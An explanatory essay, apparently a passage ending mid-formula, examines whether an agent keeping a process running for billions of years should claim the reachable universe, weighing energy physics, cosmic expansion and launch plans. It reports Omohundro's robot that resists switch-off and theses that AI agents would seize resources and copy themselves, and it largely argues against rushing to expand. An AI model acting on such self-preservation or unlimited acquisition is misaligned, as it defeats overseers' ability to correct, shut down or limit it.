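# Claiming the reachable universe to keep a process running for billions of years

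## Why would anyone claim the universe to keep one process running?

An agent that wants a process to last as long as possible seems to have a reason to gather all the matter and energy it can reach, and to begin soon. The process, which might be a computation, a mind, a society or a machine, needs energy to run. Most of the universe's energy is in other galaxies, and the expansion of space is carrying them out of reach. Philosophers and computer scientists have made versions of this argument about future civilizations and artificial agents, using the same reasoning for both. Whether the argument works depends partly on physics and partly on decision theory, the study of how an agent with given aims and beliefs should choose.

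### Energy and expansion

Usable energy is energy that can still do work. A hot stove in a cold room could drive a small engine, because heat flows from the stove into the air and the engine can use that flow. Once the stove and the air reach the same temperature, the room holds just as much energy as before, but what remains is waste heat and the engine stops. Computers, bodies and engines take in usable energy and give off waste heat. Stars turn their fuel into starlight whether or not anyone collects it.

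The space between distant galaxies is growing, and the growth is speeding up. Whatever causes this acceleration is called dark energy, which in the standard model of cosmology is a constant energy density of empty space. Nothing travels through space faster than light, so an agent that starts here and now can influence only its future light cone, the places and times reachable at or below the speed of light. If the expansion were slowing down, a light signal could eventually reach any galaxy. Because it is accelerating, the distance ahead of a signal can grow faster than the signal covers it, and galaxies far enough away are already beyond any influence from here. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "affectable universe" for the region that a light signal sent now could ever reach. Its radius is about 16.5 billion light years, and galaxies are continually leaving it.

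The Milky Way, Andromeda and some fifty smaller galaxies form the Local Group, which gravity holds together as the universe expands. Expansion is therefore a reason to hurry only when claiming galaxies beyond the Local Group. Starting about 150 billion years from now, separate groups of galaxies will no longer be able to affect one another, a period cosmologists call the era of isolation.

### The argument in premises

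No single author set out the whole argument. Pieced together from several, it has five premises and a conclusion.

1. The process uses up usable energy for as long as it runs.
2. The stock of usable energy within the agent's reach is finite.
3. With a larger stock, the agent can keep the process running for longer.
4. Cosmic expansion is carrying distant matter out of reach for good, so an agent that waits will get less.
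5. The agent values each further stretch of the process by more than it costs to secure.

Therefore the agent has a reason to claim all the matter and energy it can reach, as early as it can.

In the simplest model of premise 3, an agent with a stock E of usable energy can run a process that draws power P for a time T = E/P, so doubling the energy doubles the time. The model assumes that the agent can bring the energy to the process (or the process to the energy), that the energy can be stored without loss until it is used, and that the process stops only when the energy runs out.

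### Origins in Bostrom and Omohundro

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) is the best-known statement of the idea that unclaimed energy is a loss. Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the larger group of galaxies containing the Local Group, has 10^13 stars. Computers built around one star might perform 10^42 operations per second, and a human brain perhaps 10^17. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives 10^38 simulated people alive at once, so each century of delay in settling the supercluster forgoes about 10^38 lives, or some 10^29 per second. With only biological humans, ten billion to a star, the loss still exceeds 10^13 lives per second. These inputs are very uncertain, but Bostrom's argument depends only on their being huge, not on their exact values.

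Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" supports less of the argument than its title suggests. The waste he describes comes from stars burning unused, which would happen even in a universe that did not expand. He also did not conclude that anyone should rush. Galaxies last for billions of years, while human choices now might shift the date of settlement by years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so raising the chance that settlement happens at all by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. An agent persuaded by this would put safety far ahead of speed, however much territory it thought it should eventually have.

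Bostrom asked what people ought to do, whereas the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro asked what artificial agents would do. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced agents would show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. His standard example, which appears in a conference talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, matter and free (usable) energy, because having more of them helps with almost any goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) argues that such agents would explore space because most resources are there, and that they would prefer to arrive early so that they could use the resources for longer and get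 to them before others. Cosmic expansion adds a third reason to hurry, which would apply even to an agent alone in the universe.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed Omohundro's idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, because those means help with almost any goal. Someone who hopes to open a bakery and someone who hopes to sail round the world both have a reason to save money. Bostrom's list of such means includes resources, and his reasons for including them come close to the argument above. Extra computing resources, he wrote, could run a superintelligence (an agent far more capable than any human) faster or "for a longer duration", or could create additional lives, and extra matter could go into backups and defences. He thought acquiring these resources would take the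 agent little effort, because it could use von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find. The agent would need only one successful launch, and the probe's descendants would continue the expansion. An agent with no rivals would send probes in all directions, and its territory would grow until the accelerating expansion of the universe put everything further out of reach.

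Bostrom applied this reasoning even to an agent that cares only about its home planet, since it could put distant resources toward guarding the planet and computing how best to use it. He also named cases in which the reasoning fails. If probes take many resources to build, expansion may use more than it gains, and an agent that starts late may find that competitors already hold everything.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom estimated that the reachable resources could support at least 10^58 human lives, nearly all of them digital. The forum post *How big is the cosmic endowment* reproduces the passage. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of part of the book, gives the computation behind that number as about 10^85 operations.

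None of these works is mainly about keeping one thing going, but a thought experiment in *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in the reference pages of the web forum LessWrong, comes closer. In it, a superintelligence wants only to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. *Instrumental convergence* considers it unlikely that the agent could do as well by acquiring nothing more as it could by using most of the mass and energy of every star it can reach before the star passes over the cosmological horizon. The entry measures success in probability-years, so a year in which the button has a fifty per cent chance of being down counts as half a year. Holding down a button takes very little energy, so if the stars help this agent, they must do so mainly by making an interruption less likely, through guards, spare parts and repairs. Premise 3 thus covers two mechanisms, energy as fuel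 and energy as protection, and a reason to doubt one may not apply to the other.

The same entry contains a useful test for claims of this kind. A $20,000 plane ticket will get a traveller to San Francisco, which beats staying at home, but a $400 ticket gets there too. Likewise, an argument that an agent should gather resources must show that gathering them beats the other ways of reaching its goal, not just doing nothing. For a long-running process, the main alternative would be to stay in the Local Group and use its energy sparingly, and claiming the rest of the reachable universe has to do better than that.

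### Three aims that are easy to confuse

An agent that wants to keep a process going could have at least three different aims. It may want the longest *duration*, meaning the time for which at least one instance of the process keeps running without a permanent end. It may want the greatest *total running time*, summed over all copies. Or it may want the process to continue for a fixed span, such as a billion years, and not care what happens afterwards.

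An agent may care about a process's total running time, summed over all copies, or about how long the process lasts. Suppose the agent divides an energy stock E among n copies that run side by side, each drawing power P. Each copy lasts for E/(nP), and their total running time is E/P, whatever n is. A stock that could run one copy for ten billion years could instead run ten copies for one billion years each. An agent that cares only about total running time has no reason to prefer either plan, but one that cares about duration will run one copy and keep any others dormant as spares. If it wants the process to last a billion years, it needs only a tenth of this stock, and the rest is useful only as insurance.

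The choice between maximizing total running time and maximizing duration matters more when the matter is far away. If an agent can't bring a remote galaxy's energy home, it can still run a copy of the process there. That copy adds to total running time as soon as it starts, but it adds to duration only if it outlasts every other copy. So the case for claiming distant matter could be overwhelming if the aim is total running time but weak if the aim is duration, even though the physics is the same.

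Much of the writing on cosmic resources is about totals. In one estimate in the *Superintelligence* passage, Bostrom assumes that each habitable planet supports a billion people for a billion years. If each life lasts a century, that comes to 10^16 lives per planet. Adding planets increases the number of lives without extending the billion years. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, also argues from quantity when he says that a chess-playing system has a reason to copy itself if the copies mean more chess. In his 2013 article, though, he recommends copies because scattering them widely makes the loss of any one less catastrophic. This second reason does bear on duration, but an observer who saw only the copies could not tell which aim had produced them.

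Duration here always means clock time, which can also be confused with subjective time. When Bostrom considered what present people might gain from settling the supercluster, he wrote of lives lasting perhaps billions of *subjective* years. A simulated mind that runs a thousand times faster than a brain would live through a thousand subjective years in one calendar year, probably using much more power. It could therefore experience more than a slower mind and still end sooner.

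### Bounded, unbounded and satiable goals

Premise 5 depends on the agent's goal, particularly on whether there is a limit to how well it can be achieved. An *unbounded* goal has no such limit. A stamp collector who values the thousandth stamp as much as the first has an unbounded goal. A *bounded* goal has a maximum value, however many resources the agent spends on it. Someone who wants a house to be safe from burglars has a bounded goal, because the best possible result is certain safety. Each new lock brings the house closer to that result, but no number of locks achieves it. A *satiable* goal is a bounded goal whose maximum the agent can reach with finite resources. Catching a particular train is a satiable goal, because a second ticket adds nothing once the traveller is aboard.

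If x stands for resources, log(1 + x) is an unbounded value, x/(1 + x) is bounded by 1 but never reaches it, and the smaller of x and 1 is satiable, reaching its maximum at x = 1. The logarithm has diminishing returns, which people often mistake for a limit. Bostrom remarks that wealth adds little to a person's well-being once basic needs are met. A logarithmic value flattens in much the same way, but with enough resources it still exceeds any given level.

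An agent that values every further year of its process equally has an unbounded goal. If it values each year one per cent less than the year before, the goal becomes bounded, since 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² and so on adds up to 100, so even an endless run is worth only a hundred times the first year. Such discounting does not by itself remove the reason to expand. Bostrom points out that the agent would discount the resources spent on a probe launched a hundred million years from now by about the same factor as the value of what the probe will bring in.

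Running a process for a billion years takes a limited amount of energy, but an agent may keep acquiring resources beyond that amount if it cares about the *chance* that the process lasts that long. Its goal then resembles the householder's, and Bostrom has argued that goals just as modest could lead to unlimited acquisition.

### What the argument depends on

Premise 1 leaves open how much energy a process needs, and so whether the Local Group alone could supply it for billions of years. Premises 2 and 4 raise the question of how much matter real spacecraft could reach and what reaching it would require. Premise 3 depends heavily on whether energy in a distant galaxy can lengthen the life of one process or can only run more copies, and on whether something other than an energy shortage would end every copy first. If distant matter serves as protection, it is also unclear how many copies are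 enough and how far apart they must be. Rivals may want the same galaxies, and copies may drift from the aim the agent gave them. Premise 5 leaves open which goals more resources would help achieve, and whether a bounded goal removes the reason to expand. Even an agent whose goal does benefit would have to ask whether the benefit exceeds everything the expansion would use up and put at risk.

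## How much energy does a process need to run for billions of years?

In the duration formula T = E/P, P is the average power, in watts (joules per second), used by the process and everything it depends on, including cooling and repairs. E includes only the energy that reaches the process in a form it can use. If a power plant has a mass m of fuel and turns a fraction η of the fuel's rest energy mc² into usable energy, then E = ηmc² and T = ηmc²/P.

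One kilogram of anything has a rest energy of 9 × 10^16 joules. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7% of that, or 6.3 × 10^14 joules per kilogram. A billion years is 3.2 × 10^16 seconds. With no losses in conversion, a process running that long would need the following amounts.

| Power | Comparable to | Energy for 10^9 years | Mass of hydrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 W | A human brain | 6.3 × 10^17 J | 1 tonne |
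| 1 MW | A small data centre | 3.2 × 10^22 J | 50,000 tonnes |
| 20 TW | Present world energy use | 6.3 × 10^29 J | 10^12 tonnes |
| 3.8 × 10^26 W | The Sun's output | 1.2 × 10^43 J | 1.9 × 10^25 tonnes |

The third row rounds up slightly. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, an average of 19 TW.

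The first three amounts are tiny compared with a planet. Water is one-ninth hydrogen by mass, and Earth's water holds enough hydrogen to sustain present world energy use for about 160 trillion years. The fourth amount is about 1% of the Sun's mass, or ten times Jupiter's mass, so no planet in the solar system could supply it. All four figures assume that someone can fuse ordinary hydrogen, which existing reactor designs don't attempt. The reaction is so slow that a cubic metre of the Sun's core gives off only a few hundred watts.

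### What each source of energy yields

Fuels differ enormously in how much of their rest energy they release.

| Source | Share of rest energy released | Mass for 1 MW over 10^9 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical fuel | 0.00000001% | 3.5 trillion tonnes |
| A Sun-like star over its whole life | 0.07% | 500,000 tonnes |
| Complete fusion of hydrogen | 0.7% | 50,000 tonnes |
| Matter falling into a black hole without spin | 5.7% | 6,200 tonnes |
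| Matter falling into a fast-spinning black hole | 20–30% | 1,200–1,800 tonnes |

A Sun-like star is inefficient because it burns only about 10% of its fuel, according to *The Habitability of Planets Orbiting M-dwarf Stars* (2016). Fusion turns 0.7% of the mass of the hydrogen it burns into energy, so the star converts only about 0.07% of its fuel's mass. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) reached the same figure by multiplying the Sun's luminosity by its lifetime.

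Converting the starlight into useful work need not lose much more energy. Wright (2023) showed in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* that the maximum efficiency is the Carnot efficiency, 1 − T/T*, where T* is the temperature of the star's surface and T is the temperature of the radiators that shed the waste heat. In his earlier *Dyson Spheres* (2020), a shell of collectors around the Sun at Earth's distance would have radiators at 390 K and could reach 93% efficiency. Reaching 99% would require colder and therefore larger radiators, and a shell of the same thickness would then need 2.4 solar masses of material.

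A modest process doesn't need such refinements. With today's solar panels, which convert about 20% of the light, 1 MW takes some 3,700 square metres at Earth's distance from the Sun, or half a football pitch. But Wright notes that collectors trying to store a star's whole output would soon hold so much energy that they would break apart. A process that runs on starlight therefore lasts at most as long as its star, and the Sun will burn steadily for about five billion more years.

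Hydrogen remains usable as fuel for billions of years, and the giant planets contain large amounts of it. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026) proposed fusing helium and hydrogen from their atmospheres to light the Earth artificially. The chosen reactions burn mostly helium and yield 1.3 × 10^14 joules per kilogram, about a fifth of what hydrogen fusion gives. Harry still estimated that the solar system's giant planets could supply 4.9 × 10^40 joules, enough to replace all the sunlight that reaches Earth (173,000 TW) for 9.1 × 10^15 years. The reactors would float deep inside Jupiter's atmosphere at a working temperature of about 10^8 K. Nobody has built anything like them, so the estimate is more useful as an inventory of fuel than as a forecast. This energy would support present world energy use for 8 × 10^19 years, or a 1 MW process for 10^27 years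 if nothing else stopped it. At the Sun's rate of output, it would last four million years.

Red dwarfs, the smallest stars, naturally burn slowly. A star's lifetime is its fuel divided by its luminosity. Among small stars, luminosity varies roughly with the cube of the mass, so a star with a tenth of the Sun's mass has a tenth of the fuel but burns it at a thousandth of the rate, and should last a hundred times longer. Its lifetime is about ten times longer still because its material circulates through the centre, allowing it to burn nearly all its hydrogen. *The Habitability of Planets Orbiting M-dwarf Stars* gives a total lifetime of 12 trillion years. The calculations in *A Dying Universe* give a similar result, with helium making up 90% of such a star after about 11 trillion years. The star's average output is less than a thousandth of the Sun's, but that is still ten billion times the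 world's present energy use. A process near a red dwarf could run on solar panels alone for trillions of years if something kept replacing the panels.

The highest yields come from black holes. Matter falling towards one usually goes into orbit first and forms a disk. Friction heats the disk, which radiates energy away as the matter spirals inwards. At the innermost stable orbit, the matter drops in with its remaining energy, so the yield is the energy released before that point. For a non-spinning black hole of mass M, that orbit has a radius r of 6GM/c², where G is the gravitational constant. Newton's formula for the energy released by a mass m, GMm/2r, gives mc²/12, or 8.3% of mc². Allowing for the curvature of spacetime lowers this to the 5.7% that *Supermassive Black Holes in X-rays* (2025) reports.

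A black hole's spin lets matter orbit closer in before it falls, which raises the energy yield. The theoretical maximum is 42% of the matter's mass, but *Astrophysical Black Holes* (2019) gives a practical range of 20–30% for fast spin, and *Black Holes at Work* (2009) puts the plausible maximum at 32%.

A small process would gain too little from a black hole to justify the trip. The nearest known one is more than 1,500 light years away, and using it would save a 1 MW process less than 50,000 tonnes of hydrogen. Large users have more to gain, since a disk around a black hole of stellar mass could emit hundreds of times as much power as an ordinary star, according to *A Dyson Sphere around a black hole* (2021). Theory predicts that the hole itself emits Hawking radiation, but only about 10^-30 watts for a hole of five solar masses.

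### Making a star last longer

An agent that depends on a particular star might try to extend the star's life. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) traces the idea to Hubert Reeves, who suggested in 1985 that mixing the Sun's unburned outer hydrogen into its core, perhaps with nuclear weapons, could lengthen its life about tenfold. A tenfold increase makes sense because the Sun would otherwise burn only a tenth of its fuel. The same year, David Criswell worked out an alternative, now called star-lifting, which removes mass from the star. A lighter star has less pressure at its core, so it burns more slowly.

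Scoggins and Kipping (2022), in *Lazarus Stars*, estimated how much longer star-lifting would make a star last. They used computed life histories of stars with different masses to work out how quickly a star would have to lose mass to keep the sunlight on its planets constant. The Sun would have to lose about 2 × 10^19 kilograms a year, or 2% of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres. If the lifted material stayed inside Earth's orbit, the Sun's hydrogen-burning life would grow from about 10 billion years to 20 billion. If the material left the solar system, Earth would drift outwards, the Sun would have to stay brighter to compensate, and its hydrogen-burning life would be 16 billion years. The lifting would take between 0.03% and 3% of the Sun's energy output.

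Harry found a far smaller gain when he simulated the Sun directly. Removing 5 × 10^19 kilograms a year extended its remaining hydrogen-burning life from 4.7 billion years to 5.1 billion. Scoggins and Kipping probably found a larger gain because they modeled the Sun's loss of mass by switching from one ordinary star's history to that of a lighter one, which they acknowledged was an approximation. A naturally lighter star of the same age has used up less of its core hydrogen than the Sun has. Harry's simulation kept the depleted core, so his figure deserves more weight for the Sun, though it rests on a single run at a constant rate of removal. Even in that run, Earth stayed in the habitable zone, the range of distances at which a planet can have liquid water, for 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion.

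Scoggins and Kipping suggest a more drastic plan, which is to strip a Sun-like star down to a red dwarf of a tenth of its mass, then feed the stored material back in while extracting the products of fusion. This avoids the problem of the depleted core because the contents of such a small star would mix thoroughly. Ten loads of fuel, each lasting about five trillion years, would last some 50 trillion years in total. The stripping would use at most a third of the star's energy output. They concede that holding the lifted mass in a stable orbit requires "a leap of the imagination".

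Even the least power-intensive form of star-lifting takes about 10^23 watts. That might be reasonable for an agent that wants to keep a whole biosphere in natural sunlight, but for a process drawing a megawatt, storing hydrogen would be far simpler.

### The least energy a computation can use

If the process is a computation, the power it draws depends on its design, but physics sets a minimum for one kind of step, erasing a bit. Suppose a memory cell could hold 0 or 1, and the machine resets it to 0 either way. Two possible states have become one, so the cell's entropy has fallen by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so entropy elsewhere must rise by at least that much. If the entropy leaves as heat into surroundings at temperature T, the heat is at least kT ln 2, which is called the Landauer limit.

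Erasing a bit takes at least 2.9 × 10^-23 joules at 3 K, just above the temperature of the background radiation that fills space, and a hundred times more at room temperature. If a simulated brain performed Bostrom's 10^17 operations per second and erased one bit per operation at the 3 K limit, it would draw three millionths of a watt, and running it for a billion years would take a seventh of a gram of hydrogen. Real simulations would surely erase many more bits than that, but it would take seven million bits per operation to match the power use of a biological brain.

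The temperature in the formula is the one at which the machine sheds its heat, and cold surfaces radiate weakly. A machine drawing 1 MW could cool itself at 300 K with about 2,200 square metres of radiator. At 3 K it would need about 680,000 square kilometres, an area larger than France. A process that has to run fast may therefore do better at a higher temperature, even though each erasure then uses more energy. In *Dyson Spheres*, where the radiators are at 390 K, one star's light could still support about 10^47 operations per second, 100,000 times Bostrom's assumption for a computer of that size.

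Energy is a stand-in for the resource that erasure uses up. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) identifies that resource as negentropy, the difference between a system's maximum possible entropy and its actual entropy. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature. Temperature matters only when the machine gets rid of entropy by heating its surroundings. Proposals to save energy by waiting for a colder universe assume that it does this.

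Existing computers use far more energy than Landauer's limit, partly because they need to be reliable. *Refining Landauer's Stack* (2020) calculates that erasing a bit with the error rate of ordinary computer memory, around one failure in 10^22 writes, takes at least 66 kT, nearly a hundred times the limit. Logic operations at the time used about a thousand times more than that. Computing faster also takes more energy, and *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?* (2023) calls Landauer's bound "almost useless" for analysing real computers, which must finish in a limited time. Still, the gap looks like an engineering problem. *Landauer-Limited Dissipation in Quantum-Flux-Parametron Logic* (2025) models superconducting circuits with realistically imperfect parts that would dissipate only about seven times the limit.

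### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can avoid most erasures. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) recounts how Landauer argued in 1961 that a computation of t steps would have to release heat in proportion to t, and how Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation has a reversible version, in which every step can be undone. The machine keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then retraces its steps to restore its memory to its starting state. A calculation with 10^15 steps and a thousand-bit answer would then require erasing about a thousand bits instead of up to 10^15. This method needs more memory and more steps.

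Heat also limits reversible computers less than irreversible ones. An irreversible computer can't run faster than its surface can radiate the heat it produces, so its maximum speed grows with its surface area. *Engines of Parsimony* (2020) finds that a reversible computer's maximum speed grows with the square root of the product of its surface area and volume. Making a spherical computer ten times wider therefore lets it run 100 times faster if it is irreversible and about 316 times faster if it is reversible.

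Current hardware achieves little of this saving. Some experimental circuits recover part of the energy they use in switching, but *RENESIS* (2026) points out that such a circuit loses the full switching energy when it erases a bit. That energy is far more than kT ln 2.

### Errors, repairs and spare parts

Reversible computing doesn't eliminate all energy use, because real machines make mistakes and wear out. If it did, a process could run forever on no energy, and premise 1 of the argument for expansion would be false. Heat occasionally flips a bit. A repair program can find the error and move it into a spare memory cell, but the supply of clean cells is finite, and as Sandberg and colleagues explain, wiping them for reuse is an erasure, which takes energy. Quantum computers have the same problem. According to *Energetic Costs of Subspace Quantum Error Correction* (2026), the record of detected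 errors must be reset regularly, which takes at least kT of energy for each unit of entropy removed.

Running more slowly saves energy only up to a point. Bennett and colleagues describe a kind of friction in reversible computers, and the energy lost to it per operation is inversely proportional to the time the operation takes. Errors accumulate in proportion to that time, and correcting them also takes energy. If an operation lasts τ seconds, the total energy it uses has the form a/τ + bτ, where a measures the friction and b is the energy needed to correct the errors that arise each second. The total is lowest when τ = √(a/b), where it equals 2√(ab). Better engineering can shrink a and b, but as long as neither is zero, every operation uses some energy.

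An agent that mainly wants to preserve a record would need far less energy than one that wants to keep a mind thinking. The chance that heat flips a stored bit falls exponentially with the height of the energy barrier between 0 and 1, so raising the barrier by 10 kT makes flips about 22,000 times rarer. Memory that does fade needs periodic refreshing. The experiment and model in *Cost of remembering a bit of information* (2017) indicate that frequent refreshing can make the energy needed to hold a bit for a fixed time arbitrarily small, although quantum uncertainty limits how long the memory can last.

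Replacing worn-out parts could easily take more energy than all of this. Suppose a machine has mass M, rebuilding each kilogram takes e joules, and the whole machine needs rebuilding every t seconds. Upkeep then adds Me/t to the power it draws. Take a machine of 1,000 tonnes that needs 100 million joules per kilogram to rebuild, somewhere between the present figures for steel and aluminium. If its parts last a century, upkeep averages 32 kW, a small addition to a 1 MW process. If they last a decade and take ten times as much energy to make, as electronics can, upkeep averages 3.2 MW, more than the process uses. These inputs are only illustrative, but durable parts may save more energy than efficient logic. The matter can be reused many times, since a worn-out part still contains nearly all its atoms.

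### When one planetary system is enough

A process that draws a steady megawatt, plus three more for upkeep, needs about 200,000 tonnes of hydrogen to run for a billion years. A small icy moon holds far more. Even a society that used as much energy as the world does now would take about one part in 80 billion of Harry's planetary fuel every billion years. An agent running such a process doesn't need another star for fuel, let alone another galaxy, though it may want spare copies elsewhere in case of accidents.

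If the process used as much power as the Sun emits, the planets would no longer supply enough energy, but the Milky Way would still supply more than enough. The process would use about 1% of a solar mass of hydrogen every billion years, and the galaxy has over a hundred billion stars. If the agent could stop the stars from burning and store their hydrogen, the process could run for more than 10^21 years without energy from other galaxies.

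Growth changes these totals much more than duration does. World energy supply rose by 1.7% in 2025, according to the Energy Institute. At that rate, demand would match the Sun's output in about 1,800 years and the Milky Way's roughly 1,400 years later, long before a signal could cross the galaxy. Claiming more territory would not sustain such growth for long, because the volume an agent can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and demand that rises by a fixed percentage each year eventually outgrows that volume.

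## How much of the universe can be reached, and at what cost?

An agent whose process needs more resources than the Milky Way can supply would have to get them from other galaxies, and the expansion of space limits how many galaxies it could ever reach.

### Why a signal sent now can only go so far

Imagine a map that shows every galaxy at its present distance and never changes, although the real distances keep growing. Let a(t) be the scale factor, the real distance between two far-apart galaxies at time t divided by their distance today. Light covers one light year of real space each year. Once distances have doubled, a light year on the map stands for two light years of real space, so light crosses only half a light year of the map in a year. In general it crosses 1/a(t), and the total distance on the map that a signal sent now can ever cover is

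r = ∫ c dt / a(t), taken from today into the infinite future.

Measured at today's scale, the total distance light can travel is finite if the scale factor a(t) grows fast enough. In the standard model of cosmology, distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. If they did so from today, light would cross 8.65 billion light years in the first 12 billion years and half as much in each following 12 billion years as in the one before, for a total of 17.3 billion light years. Space is currently expanding a little faster than that, so the true figure is lower. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) gives it as 16.5 billion light years, which is the radius of the affectable universe.

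Ord estimated the number of galaxies in the reachable region by multiplying its volume by an estimated density of 0.0009 galaxies per cubic million light years. He got 17.5 billion, which he rounded to 20 billion because the density is so uncertain. These galaxies contain between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. But 98% of the matter in the region is either dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies, and nobody knows how to use either.

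We can see much farther than we can reach. The affectable universe fills less than 5% of the volume of the observable universe, which has a radius of 46.4 billion light years. Light from the most distant regions we see set out when the universe was far smaller, whereas a signal leaving today has to cross much more space. The signal can still reach some galaxies that are now more than 14.4 billion light years away and therefore receding faster than light, because the space behind it also expands and carries it along. But nothing that leaves today could travel beyond about 8.2 billion light years, half the signal's range, and return.

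### How range depends on speed

A craft that keeps up a constant fraction f of light speed has f times the range of light. The number of galaxies it can reach is proportional to the volume within that range, and so to f cubed. At half of light speed, the range is about 8 billion light years and contains 2.5 billion galaxies. At a tenth of light speed, the craft can reach 20 million. Below about 2%, the count depends on which galaxies are nearby, because matter is spread evenly only on scales above 300 million light years. Leaving the Milky Way from Earth's position requires about 0.2% of light speed.

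At any constant speed, the craft would reach half of their destination galaxies within 30 billion years and 99% within 100 billion. Ord notes that some stars would still be burning when nearly all the craft had arrived.

A spacecraft needs thrust to hold a constant speed, because the expansion of the universe reduces the momentum of anything that coasts. When cosmic distances have doubled, about 11 billion years from now, a coasting craft launched today at 50% of light speed will have slowed to 28%. One launched at 99% will still be moving at 96%, because near light speed a large loss of momentum reduces speed only slightly.

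An agent can recover much of the lost range by stopping to accelerate again. Sandberg (2018) reports in *Space races* that a craft launched at half of light speed could reach 4 billion light years by coasting, or 7.5 billion by stopping every billion years to regain its speed. The longer range includes more than six times as many galaxies. At 80% of light speed, stopping extends the range by 60% and multiplies the number of galaxies within reach by four.

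### What waiting costs

Each year, the radius of the affectable universe shrinks on the map by about one light year, which puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach. Its volume shrinks by about one part in five billion a year. Ord calculated what share remains within reach as these losses add up.

| Delay before setting out | Share of galaxies still reachable |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
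| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | Only the Local Group |

The percentages are nearly the same for any speed above 2% of light speed, except in the last row. At 2%, an agent could no longer leave the Local Group after about 80 billion years.

*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) argues that what matters is the relative loss, which is small even though three galaxies a year amounts to thousands of stars every second. If an agent has a probability p of launching successfully, and its craft travel at a fraction f of light speed, it can expect to reach pNf³ galaxies, where N is the number within light's range. Waiting a year reduces N by one part in five billion, so waiting increases the expected number of galaxies reached if it raises p by more than one part in five billion, or f by more than one part in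 15 billion. For a craft travelling at half of light speed, that increase in f is one centimetre per second.

Larger improvements justify much longer waits. Armstrong (2013) calculated in a forum post, *To reduce astronomical waste*, that waiting a million years for an extra 0.1% of speed would still be worthwhile. On Ord's figures, the wait would lose 0.02% of the galaxies and the extra speed would gain 0.3%. Halving the speed would lose as many galaxies as waiting some 12 billion years. Bostrom's trade of ten million years' delay for one percentage point of safety is also worthwhile on these figures, since the expansion of the universe would take about 50 million years to put 1% of the affectable universe out of reach.

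Some agents may care about how early they arrive as well as how much they reach. Sandberg shows that, for a trip of length L, waiting a time d to launch a craft of speed v₂ instead of one of speed v₁ leads to an earlier arrival if L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d. Over a billion light years, a craft close to light speed needs to be only one part in a billion faster to make up for a year's delay.

Waiting helps only while an agent's craft can still become faster or safer. After that, each further year puts three more galaxies out of reach. Readers of Armstrong's post also objected that a patient agent might lose out to rivals, and that settling nearby systems early would provide more resources for research. An agent could settle those systems while it waits to launch distant missions. Sandberg recommends gathering nearby resources first, even for an agent with no competitors, because the additional energy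 makes the later craft faster. The Local Group is the natural place to do this, since expansion isn't carrying it away.

Premise 4 of the argument for expansion is therefore true, but it doesn't support claiming everything as early as possible. The agent has reason to set out within tens of millions of years, and to spend as much of that time as is useful making the launch faster and safer.

### A plan to launch at every galaxy

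The best-known estimate of what the launch would require comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). Armstrong and Sandberg were interested in why we see no sign of aliens, and wanted to show that a civilization able to travel between stars could also travel between galaxies. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task they can perform.

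Their craft are von Neumann probes, each carrying a payload that lands on an asteroid or planet and makes the copies. They took their upper limit for the payload's mass from a 1980 design by the engineer Robert Freitas, which weighed 500 tonnes and needed 500 years to make a copy. Their smaller example was an acorn, which weighs about a gram and contains everything needed to grow a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. They settled on 30 grams, including an artificial intelligence and manipulator arms. Data storage would add little mass, since a gram of DNA can hold about 10^21 bits.

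The energy for the launch comes from a Dyson swarm, a large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg propose building it by taking Mercury apart. Half of the planet's mass, spread over a sphere with the radius of Mercury's orbit, would supply 3.9 kilograms of reflector per square metre, the same as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

In Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation, the work of surrounding the Sun with solar collectors begins with one square kilometre of panels on Mercury's surface. The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they receive as useful energy, a tenth of that energy lifts material off the planet, and turning the material into working collectors takes five years. Lifting each kilogram takes nine million joules, so in its first five years the first square kilometre lifts enough material to build roughly 670 more. Those collectors power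 the next round. Six rounds of growth at that rate would be enough to surround the Sun, so the simulation finishes in 31 years, with most of Mercury taken apart in the last four.

The swarm then powers fixed launchers, such as coilguns, which use a line of electromagnets to accelerate a craft without touching it, so the craft doesn't need to carry fuel to get up to speed. Each craft heads directly for its own galaxy, where the payload copies itself and sends more craft to the stars. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that two or three generations of machines could reach almost every star.

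Stopping is harder than starting, because the craft has to carry its own means of braking. If a rocket's exhaust speed is u times the speed of light, the ratio of its initial mass to its final mass is

m₀/m₁ = exp(artanh(v/c)/u),

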